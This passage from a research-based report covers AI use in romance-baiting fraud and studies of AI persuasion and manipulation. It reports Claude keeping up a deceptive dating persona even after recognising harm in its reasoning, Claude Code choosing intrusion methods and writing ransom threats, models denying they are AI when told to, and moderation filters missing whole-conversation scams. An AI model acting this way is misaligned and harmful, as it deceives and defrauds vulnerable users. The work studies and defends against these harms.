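Anthropic counted at least 25,000 users, so the average is at most about 94 messages per user over the two weeks, or roughly seven a day. The average persona accounted for about 500 messages, or 36 a day. Anthropic does not say whether the total includes messages the users wrote. If it does, and both sides wrote equally often, the average user received at most about 47 messages. Conversations probably varied widely in length, since some users must have left after a greeting while others stayed for much longer.

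Safeer Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who wrote as "Ella", contacted about as many people in two weeks as the whole network did, though most of them only briefly. The network stood out for how long it kept people talking.

About 120 people could write 2.36 million messages in two weeks if each sent one every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day. The division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues charted had about 260 people working on its first two stages. The volume alone would therefore not prove that a model was writing. The proof is that Anthropic could see the instructions and Claude's side of the conversations.

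GTG-15001 belongs to the third degree rather than the fourth because people and ordinary software orchestrated the campaign. The studio set the stages of the conversation, and its software ran the feed and charged for messages. Claude helped build that software, but programming a payment system is different from deciding when to press a particular person for money.

Anthropic's account does not include the total amount of money taken or the number of users who bought coins. It does help explain why Claude went along with the scheme. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing inside a single conversation showed that the user was paying under a false belief. In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in persona. In a small number, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, including in cases where users disclosed serious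 illness or acute distress, but stayed in persona anyway.

### No known fraud in which AI does the orchestration

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a long-running fraud that reached the fourth degree. In June, the Associated Press reported that security specialists feared fully automated scams would soon become common. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore", but he was talking about where the industry is heading.

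Criminals have given AI more control in related crimes. In a 2025 case, Anthropic found that one attacker had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from organisations and demand money to keep it private. The attacker may have hit at least 17 organisations within a month, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The attacker supplied written preferences about methods, but Claude made many of the decisions. It chose how to enter networks and which data to take, worked out a ransom from each victim's finances, and wrote each victim a threatening note.

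A Russian espionage group automated more of the deception itself. Its AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for recipients who had fallen for them. Anthropic reports that the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' instructions.

Both cases make it harder to argue that the fourth degree is out of reach, since a model has already made tactical and strategic decisions in one crime and run much of a phishing operation in another. But the extortion relied on fear of exposure, which doesn't require trust, and a phishing email only has to deceive someone briefly. A romance-baiting agent would have to decide over several weeks which targets to keep pursuing, when to introduce a call or an app, and when to ask for money.

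The closest test of whether AI can run a scam independently is *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), which had AI agents run romance scams in a simulated online environment. The safety features of frontier models held up, and very small models were not capable enough to run the scams independently. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download, were capable and did not refuse. This is evidence about what a criminal could attempt, but it does not show that any criminal has done it or that real people would have paid.

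### What the laboratories can and cannot see

Most of these cases come from two companies that each see only the use of their own models, which can hide much of a campaign. In the dating-app network, Claude generated the messages in the automated conversations, a second company's model suggested replies for the gig workers, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. The second company would have seen people choosing between suggested replies, which looks like the second degree. The provider of the image model might have seen only portraits. If the studio had run an open model on its own computers for the conversations, no AI company would have seen them.

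The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel ones it has found. GTG-15001 shows that AI can hold thousands of deceptive conversations at once, but not how many frauds work this way. A count of published cases would probably exaggerate the share of highly automated ones, since companies have little reason to report another worker using AI to translate love messages.

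Chance plays a part as well, because several investigations began with a tip from outside.

| Case | Degree | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodian, Burmese and Nigerian networks, OpenAI, October 2025 | First, in places second | OpenAI's own investigations; one network also texted an investigator |
| Telegram reply-writing bot, Anthropic, August 2025 | Second | Lead from an independent researcher |
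| Tools from the compounds, Di Girolamo, February 2026 | Second, with automatic replies available | Interviews with scammers, then analysis of the software |
| Fraud against Indonesian men, OpenAI, February 2026 | Third at first contact, then mixed | Not stated |
| Poipet network, OpenAI, July 2026 | First, perhaps second | Lead from WhatsApp |
| Dating-app network, Anthropic, September 2026 | Third, with second among the gig workers | Not stated |

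Another such tip came from Associated Press reporters, who told OpenAI what they had learned in the compounds. OpenAI then identified and banned three accounts that had been supporting scams, but the number of similar accounts that reporters haven't found is unknown.

The errors can make fraud look either more or less automated than it is. The preference for striking cases makes it look more automated. But the most automated operators have the most reason to stop using the large laboratories' models, because staff there may notice thousands of similar conversations and ban the accounts. The laboratories probably also miss a great deal of simple assistance, because a request to translate a friendly message looks innocent. OpenAI says that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of this kind.

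Evidence from outside the laboratories avoids some of these problems. Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders, C4ADS took apart the software, and Huber demonstrated the tools. Their findings all suggest that a person usually still sends the messages in the compounds. Because their methods were so different, their agreement is stronger evidence than more cases from one company would be.

However, all three looked at the same industry. The studio behind GTG-15001 was a software business that paid gig workers, and interviews with trafficking survivors would never have uncovered it. A small group running an open model from an ordinary office could go unnoticed by both AI laboratories and researchers who study scam compounds. Messaging services, app stores and banks are more likely to notice such a group, because its accounts and payments pass through them whichever model it uses.

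## Trust built over days and weeks in harmless-looking messages

Most of what "Ancel Mali" wrote to Shreya Datta would have been unremarkable from a real boyfriend. He admired her photographs of shelter cats and asked whether she had eaten. Those messages earned the fraudsters nothing at first, but they built trust, and weeks later she emptied her retirement account at his urging.

Long-horizon manipulation is spread over days or weeks, with early steps that prepare for a later request. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of ways AI models might pursue hidden aims, lists it as "trust building for exploitation" and compares it to a long con. It defines this as a model deliberately building rapport and a record of reliability so that it can later do something people would not otherwise have allowed.

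Such messages differ from ordinary friendliness because a fraudster would have no reason to send them if he could never make the later request, whereas a friend would still ask about dinner.

In this kind of fraud, earlier messages prepare the way for later ones. That doesn't happen in every long chat. Somebody can talk to a chatbot about a novel for six hours without any message preparing the way for another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, makes a similar distinction between a long horizon, which depends on how many decisions a task requires in sequence, and a long context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model with a short context could carry on a romance for a month by working from brief notes.

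Many short attempts don't amount to long-horizon manipulation either. If somebody sends the same person a phishing email every week, any of those emails could succeed without the others. Mali's request for the retirement money depended on his earlier messages and would have been absurd in the first one.

### What it asks of a model

A model that manipulates someone over weeks has to remember the person, keep up a consistent persona, write at plausible times, and wait for the right moment to make its request. An ordinary chatbot does little of this. It replies immediately, never writes first, and doesn't track how much time has passed between messages.

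Gressel and colleagues had to add these abilities when they built an agent for a trial with volunteers. Each morning, software gave the model its persona's life story, an agenda for the day and summaries of the previous days' chats. If a participant went quiet, another model judged whether they would welcome a message or had already said good night. The agent also took minutes to reply and stayed offline overnight.

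The agent forgot one participant's name and introduced itself a second time. Apologizing for being forgetful was enough to smooth this over, so a persona may not need to be as consistent as one would expect.

The researchers, not the model, decided when to ask the participant to install an app. They wrote a seven-day agenda that began with hobbies and food. On the fourth day the persona pretended to be ill, which drew sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve an app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to install it. The remark on the fifth day sounded like small talk about work, but its purpose was to make the later request seem natural.

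The trial was at the third of the four degrees of automation, because people had done the planning and the model conversed alone. It is therefore evidence that a model can carry out a long-horizon plan, but we can't tell from it whether a model could devise one, or change it for a target who hesitates.

### The seven-day trial

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its wider networks. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest, which left 22 people aged from 18 to over 65, living in 12 countries. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with a person and with the agent, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for at least 15 minutes a day each. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and did not tell them that either partner was a machine.

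The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and held the conversations as part of their normal working day. Like the agent, they followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks and used a persona of the opposite sex to the participant. All the conversations stayed platonic.

At the end of the week, before learning about the AI, participants rated both partners on established questionnaires covering emotional trust, reliability, trust in online settings and the feeling of connection. In one item, participants rated whether they would worry that the partner might use their hurt feelings against them. The researchers averaged the scales into an overall score for each partner and compared each participant's two scores.

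The model scored higher on trust overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand. The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). The model also scored higher on reliability, meaning confidence that a partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076), and on online trust (p = 0.085), but chance could more easily explain those gaps.

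Each partner then asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 46% (ten people) did so when the model asked, and 18% (four people) when the person asked.

The evidence for this gap is weaker than the evidence for the difference in trust. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired yes-or-no results, counts only the people who said yes to one partner and no to the other. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, six people complied only with the model and none only with the human, which gives p = 0.03. If just one person complied only with the human, the result no longer meets the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two groups did not overlap, the split is ten to four and p = 0.18. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some participants may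 have preferred the productivity app.

People trusted the model more than the human staff. Several described it as a good listener, and one called the company "almost addictive". They also sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages, which the researchers think was partly because the agent kept trying to draw them into meaningful conversation. Gressel and colleagues think that real scammers would do better than their staff, since scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. That is plausible, but a scam-compound worker who chats with 100 people in a shift has little attention for each of them. The trial compared the model only with briefly trained amateurs, so how it would do against professionals is still unknown.

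Some participants had doubts about the model, usually because it knew so much. One asked the model whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. Nearly all who had doubts decided they were talking to a person. But when the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing.

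The researchers attribute this to hindsight. The question may also have been easier, because participants now had two partners to compare and knew that exactly one was a machine. Either way, the conversations contained enough clues to identify the model, but people did not act on them until someone gave them a reason to look.

An ethics board approved the deception. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, set up automatic alerts on the chats and had a person review the chats twice a day. Afterwards they told all participants the truth and offered to delete their data. One participant wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", but the researchers recorded no harm.

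### What the trial leaves unproven

The trial had no group that got the request on the first day, so it can't show how much the six days of friendly conversation contributed. Perhaps ten people in 22 would have installed a productivity app for any pleasant stranger in a university study. For a claim about long-horizon manipulation, the lack of this comparison group is a bigger weakness than the small sample, and adding one would be fairly easy.

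The setting probably made people more trusting too. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which linked the request to the university's reputation. This may have raised both rates, but it can't explain why the model did better than the person.

Installing a free app is also a small favor, and people who would do it for a new friend might refuse to send that friend $1,000. Gressel and colleagues make the same point, and say that their 46% is not a forecast of financial losses. The trial also leaves out the Hook stage, in which most real targets stop replying, because its participants had agreed to chat every day. It lasted only a week, while Datta's fraud lasted almost three months, long enough for a persona to contradict itself many times.

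### Why message filters miss it

AI companies offer moderation tools that check text for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. They had a language model write the conversations because they thought it unethical to send real victims' chats to outside companies. Three experts on romance-baiting fraud checked 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers ran every message through each tool and counted a conversation as flagged if the tool flagged any message in it.

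| Moderation tool | Tax scams flagged | E-commerce scams flagged | Romance-baiting flagged | Romance-baiting flagged for a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective API | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages and found only false alarms. OpenAI's tool, for example, had labeled a teasing compliment about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

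Of the three zeros in the last column, Llama Guard's is the most informative. OpenAI's and Google's tools look for abusive language and missed every kind of fraud, so their failure isn't specific to long-running scams. Llama Guard flagged nearly all the tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. It flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations because these covered only the Hook and Line stages, in which nobody asks for money. The messages were harmful only as part of a plan to defraud the victim, and no single message contained that plan.

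A stricter filter would not solve this, because even rare errors add up over a week of chat, and genuine friends write as many messages as fraudsters. If false alarms were spread evenly, OpenAI's 18.8% false-alarm rate would mean that the tool misjudged only about one message in every 1,000 to 1,700.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the same weakness outside fraud. A user might mention worries in several conversations, and a system could later combine them to steer the user's choices towards a hidden goal. A check that looks at each reply on its own could approve most of the replies.

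Gressel and colleagues propose examining whole conversations for patterns such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to money. Some evidence suggests that the messages change measurably around this turn. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) uses a collection of 83 real romance frauds, averaging about 638 messages each. For 47 of them, it analyzes the last 80 messages before the first request for money. Scores for how closely the two sides' messages aligned began to diverge as the fraudster went from maintaining rapport to carrying out the scam. But the researchers had found the request by hand and worked backwards from it, while a warning system would have to detect the change without knowing whether a request was coming.

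*PreScam* (2026) tested current models on 11,573 scam conversations drawn from reports by victims and other users. The models had to judge whether a conversation was nearing its end and predict the scammer's next move. They picked up some warning signs but did poorly at tracking how the risk grew from one turn to the next.

Sometimes an agent's instructions are more direct evidence than its messages. In the seven-day trial, the agent received its persona, aims and daily agenda in writing, so anyone who read those instructions would have seen the plan. A company that checks only the messages misses this evidence. But instructions can also look innocent, as they did in the dating-app network.

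### Asking whether it is a machine

A target's simplest defence is to ask whether they are talking to an AI. Gressel and colleagues tested this by giving their persona's instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The instructions included an order to hide that the persona was an AI. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each, ranging from "Are you a bot?" to an appeal to the ethics of deceiving people. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

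Newer models show the same weakness as those older ones. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 17 text models with questions written by real people. When the instructions gave the models a role and did not mention disclosure, they admitted to being AI in between 8% and 92% of cases. The institute then added one sentence telling the best performers in text and speech not to admit it, and their rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90% with no role or instruction to below 5%.

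Giving a model a professional role can be enough to make it stop disclosing that it is an AI, even without an instruction to hide it. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models revealed that they were AI in more than 99% of answers when they had no professional role, and in 36.2% when they had one. The questions were about the source of the model's expertise, which is less direct than asking "Are you a bot?". Models playing a financial adviser disclosed most often, but still only in 60.1% of answers. The "professor" of a fake investment club would be a persona of this type.

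The institute had 784 people imagine an ambiguous conversation and write what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the responses asked directly. The share was lower in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. People there more often asked for proof, such as a video call, which fraudsters already prepare for.

Longer conversations did not reliably make a persona slip. After 20 turns, the same model could become more likely to disclose that it was an AI, less likely or neither, depending on the subject. Twenty turns is also less than a single day of the conversations that Gressel and colleagues used to test the filters.

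### What weeks of conversation do to people

There seems to be no blinded trial longer than seven days. Longer studies use systems that people know are artificial, and they mostly measure attachment or opinion rather than whether people comply with a request that requires a sacrifice. They can still show whether weeks of conversation produce the kind of trust a manipulator would need.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They altered the model's internal calculations directly, which let them adjust its warmth by degrees. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

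On 100-point scales, people who talked to the warm versions felt 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than those who talked to the cold versions, and 10 points more understood. They also relied on the model more and were more comfortable telling it personal things, by 2 to 3 points each. But they enjoyed it less over time. People initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, and after 20 sessions the gap was 4 points. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth, and a month of conversation had no measurable benefit for mental health.

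Attachment that outlasts enjoyment would be useful to a manipulator, because a target may keep replying after the novelty has gone. Subject matter had an even larger effect on reliance. People assigned to talk about emotional and personal matters, the same subjects fraudsters steer towards, relied on the model 7 points more in the first week than those who discussed politics, and 10 points more by the fourth.

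Half the participants had a model with access to their earlier chats. They easily noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most outcomes. *Tailored to you* (2026) found somewhat different results. Among 992 people who sought advice from a model over five days, personalisation changed how they sought advice and shared information. A fraudster still needs memory to avoid contradictions and to use what the target has revealed.

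Fraudsters encourage isolation because an outsider can end the fraud, as Datta's brother did. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on isolation from a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Both shares barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics. Among participants who could talk about anything, the share choosing AI rose from 24.9% to 34.4%, and the share choosing a human fell from 80.5% to 75.1%. These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whether participants confided less in their friends.

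*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports other results from the same trial, so it is not independent evidence. It found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it, but either could have caused the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the app Character.AI for about a year and links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and they may differ from those who dropped out.

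The best evidence against a strong effect is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). In the study, 3,160 American voters used a custom-built assistant for four weeks, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Some participants then spent eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single open argument with a chatbot moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

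Familiarity with an assistant evidently did not make people easy to influence. The effect looked somewhat larger among those who had trusted the assistant beforehand, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants were also slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

But this experiment tested many short attempts, and no early message prepared users for a later one. The users also chose the subjects. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four people in ten never encountered it. In a romance-baiting fraud, the persona can bring up investments whenever it likes, and spends weeks making that moment seem natural. A result of 0.034 is good reason to doubt that an assistant can slowly shift its users' politics by dropping hints, but it is much weaker evidence about the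 effect of a direct request after weeks of preparation.

The missing experiment would combine the two designs by making the same large request of three groups. The request would come from a stranger in the first group, from a partner who had spent four weeks preparing for it in the second, and from a partner who had chatted for four weeks with no such purpose in the third. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the preparation from that of acquaintance alone.

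### A companion app that sells messages

A company might tell users openly that its app's companions are artificial and charge for each message. Users may grow as attached as fraud victims do, and the company would profit from that attachment. Would this be long-horizon manipulation?

An AI can be open about being an AI and still manipulate people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat briefly with companions on six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, the companions answered 37.4% of the goodbyes with guilt, pleading or some other pressure to stay. On the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, they never did, so a companion can function without such tactics.

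In an experiment with 1,161 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics prolong conversations. Participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages after an ordinary farewell from a chatbot, and 3.6 more when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, not enjoyment. On an app that charges by the message, each of those replies would have cost the user money.

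This is manipulation, but over a short period. The apps used it after only four exchanges, to influence the user's next message. The ordinary chat before the goodbye also passes the test of the missing request. Even if the company could never ask for anything more, it would still have a reason to provide that chat, because the user is paying for conversation.

The answer changes if the company uses early messages to prepare for a later sale. Suppose a companion is free for a month, says more and more often that it needs the user, and then requires a subscription. Some of this already happens. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that kept expressing needs and made them feel responsible. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. The company may have planned such behaviour to make money, or the model may have learned to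 imitate a needy partner. The user would see the same messages either way, and only the company's designs, tests and pricing decisions could show which it was.

The dating-app network that used Claude falls between this app and romance-baiting. It sold conversation, as a companion app does, and took users through planned stages, but it lied about who was writing. Its users did not know what they were buying, which makes it a fraud even if it never made a large request of them.

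## Persuasion, deception and manipulation, and how strongly AI moves people

To measure how AI influences people, researchers have to separate manipulation from deception, and both from ordinary persuasion. An AI companion can pressure its users even when it is open about being artificial, and a fraudster can mislead someone using only true statements. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposed definitions that Google DeepMind later used to test one of its own models.

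### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is influence that is meant to change what a person believes or does and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting information. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation doesn't always involve deception, since someone can play on a friend's guilt without saying anything false.

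Coercion, such as threatening violence, doesn't count as persuasion because it leaves the person no real choice. In a scam compound, the managers coerce the workers, and the workers manipulate the targets. A fake police officer who threatens a target with arrest is harder to classify. The threat is empty, so this is deception, but a target who believes it may feel they have no choice.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and manipulation causes it even if nothing else goes wrong. Outcome harm is what follows from the decision, such as lost savings. If Shreya Datta's brother had exposed "Ancel Mali" before her first deposit, she would have lost no money, but Mali would still have manipulated her for weeks. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. For example, a well-informed friend might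 persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

People often mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

### Three cases that test the definitions

Suppose the "professor" of an investment group posts ten genuine, profitable trades and leaves out forty that lost money. Each post is accurate, but readers will conclude that the professor usually wins. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the techniques that can make persuasion harmful. It is also deception if the professor wants readers to draw the false conclusion. Datta's first withdrawal worked the same way, because a genuine payout gave her a false belief about every later deposit.

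Selecting facts is not enough to count as manipulation, because all advocates do it. A jury knows that the defence lawyer is presenting one side, but the members of the investment group think they are seeing a complete record.

In the second case, a persona writes that it has been thinking about the target all day. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems can't have emotions or bonds, so affection from a model always risks deceiving people. But even if a model had feelings of some kind, the persona would still deceive the target, who would be growing attached to a French wine trader who does not exist. An app that openly says its companion is artificial avoids that false belief. The companion's warmth might still weaken the user's judgement, but it might not, because people also listen more readily to good arguments from someone they like.

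The third case is a fake brokerage website that copies correct share prices from a real exchange. The site deceives visitors about who runs it, and the correct prices make the deception more convincing because they are the part a careful visitor can check. Several of the experiments below measure honesty by checking a model's claims one at a time, a method that would give a perfect score to an impostor who quoted only accurate figures.

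### Nine studies of a model with a hidden goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on manipulation rather than persuasion in general. Its nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the steered condition, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting one of two investment funds, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the unsteered condition, it had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges. In the third condition, participants had no AI and turned over cards with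 short, one-sided arguments. Comparing the AI conditions with the cards shows what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided written arguments.

In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements for a problem such as poor sleep.

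Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the model or cards promoted one side. Those who began neutral or on that side counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards its end of the scale. Those who began on the other side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint.

The researchers then asked participants to commit by signing a petition or agreeing to talk to a financial or health adviser. Finally, they asked for money. Participants could give up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group or try the supplement, or stake about $1 extra on the investment strategy they had chosen. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

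Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. In finance, 316 of the 644 people in the steered condition (49%) strengthened their view, compared with 99 of the 588 who read cards (17%). The odds were therefore 316 to 328 in the steered condition and 99 to 489 among those who read cards, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76.

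| Odds ratio against the cards (steered / unsteered) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped view | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The steered model changed what people thought more than what they did. In finance, 65% of those who began on the other side switched sides after talking to the model, compared with 35% after reading the cards, while 62% staked their bonus after talking to the model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In policy, 40% signed the petition after talking to the model and 34% after reading the cards. Chance could explain the differences in policy donations and in requests for financial advice.

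In health, only two of the eight differences were statistically significant. The steered model reversed more people's views than the cards did. The unsteered model strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did, which was the opposite of the expected effect.

Much of the gap between health and finance in the table comes from the cards, so it doesn't show that people resist AI on health. The steered model strengthened the views of more people in health (59%) than in finance (49%). But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, and strengthened the views of 58% of readers. The finance cards, written as analysts' opinions, strengthened the views of 17%. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which the researchers think may be due to its safety training.

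Akbulut and colleagues compared India with Britain and with the United States on every measure in every subject, and found a difference in 22 of 24 comparisons. Britain and the United States differed in only five of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves and give money in health and policy, although fewer of them strengthened their views. The researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons and do not give odds ratios by country, so the results don't show that the model influenced people more in one country than in another. People in India may sign petitions more readily, whatever they have just read.

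### Propensity and efficacy

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics under given instructions. Efficacy is how much an interaction changes what people believe or do, compared with a control condition. In these studies, higher propensity often did not come with higher efficacy.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity only in the policy studies. A second language model searched each of Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning a group of people, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the steered model's replies and 8.8% of the unsteered model's. Yet the two versions did not clearly differ on any of the four policy outcomes. About 49% of opponents flipped after talking to the steered model and 46% after talking to the unsteered one.

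One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to change their minds or act in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned others or cast doubt on outside sources of information. But the model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting, in which case their resistance led to the tactic and not the other way around.

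Another possibility is that the facts and arguments caused most of the change in both conditions. The efficacy figures count everyone who changed, whether a sound argument or a manipulative one persuaded them, so they measure the model's total persuasiveness but not how much of it came from manipulation.

The count of tactics also has weaknesses. The second model was about 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult. The numbers also look larger when counted by conversation than by reply. If tactics were spread evenly over replies, about 37% of unsteered five-reply conversations and 84% of steered ones would contain at least one tactic.

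Propensity and efficacy are sometimes related. Steering changed more minds in health and strengthened more views in finance. But nobody counted the tactics in those subjects, so we don't know whether the steered model was more manipulative there or only argued harder. The finding is that a developer can't estimate one from the other. A model may be very persuasive while rarely manipulating, or may pressure users constantly and only annoy them.

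### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most other large experiments concern politics and do not separate manipulation from rational persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

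They varied the models' instructions, size and training, and how much the models knew about the participant. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Instructions to use well-known psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than the simple instruction.

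The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI trained the later one differently after the initial stage. The researchers also improved a small model that anyone can download. They had it write at least 12 possible replies each time, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

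Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average. The models received participants' starting opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They saw no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

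The most persuasive conditions also tended to be the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make up facts produced more false claims without changing opinions any further. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, said "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of good ones.

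Rand, Hause Lin and others also ran experiments on real elections, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. The chatbot slightly strengthened support among people who already favoured its candidate, and had a larger effect on opponents. Results were similar in Canada and Poland. Facts about policy worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

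The finding about facts may not hold for all newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people, using the same fact-heavy instruction as the British team. The instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3, though that rise is small enough to be chance. These effects are based on the share of people who supported the chatbot's position, so they aren't comparable with results on the 100-point scale in the British experiments.

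Chen and colleagues also found that conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Suggestions for concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link with persuasion, and GPT-5 made many of them when it wasn't told to focus on facts. This link is only a correlation, and a chatbot may suggest action because someone already agrees. Still, the findings show that a rule about what makes AI persuasive can fail within a year, when the models change.

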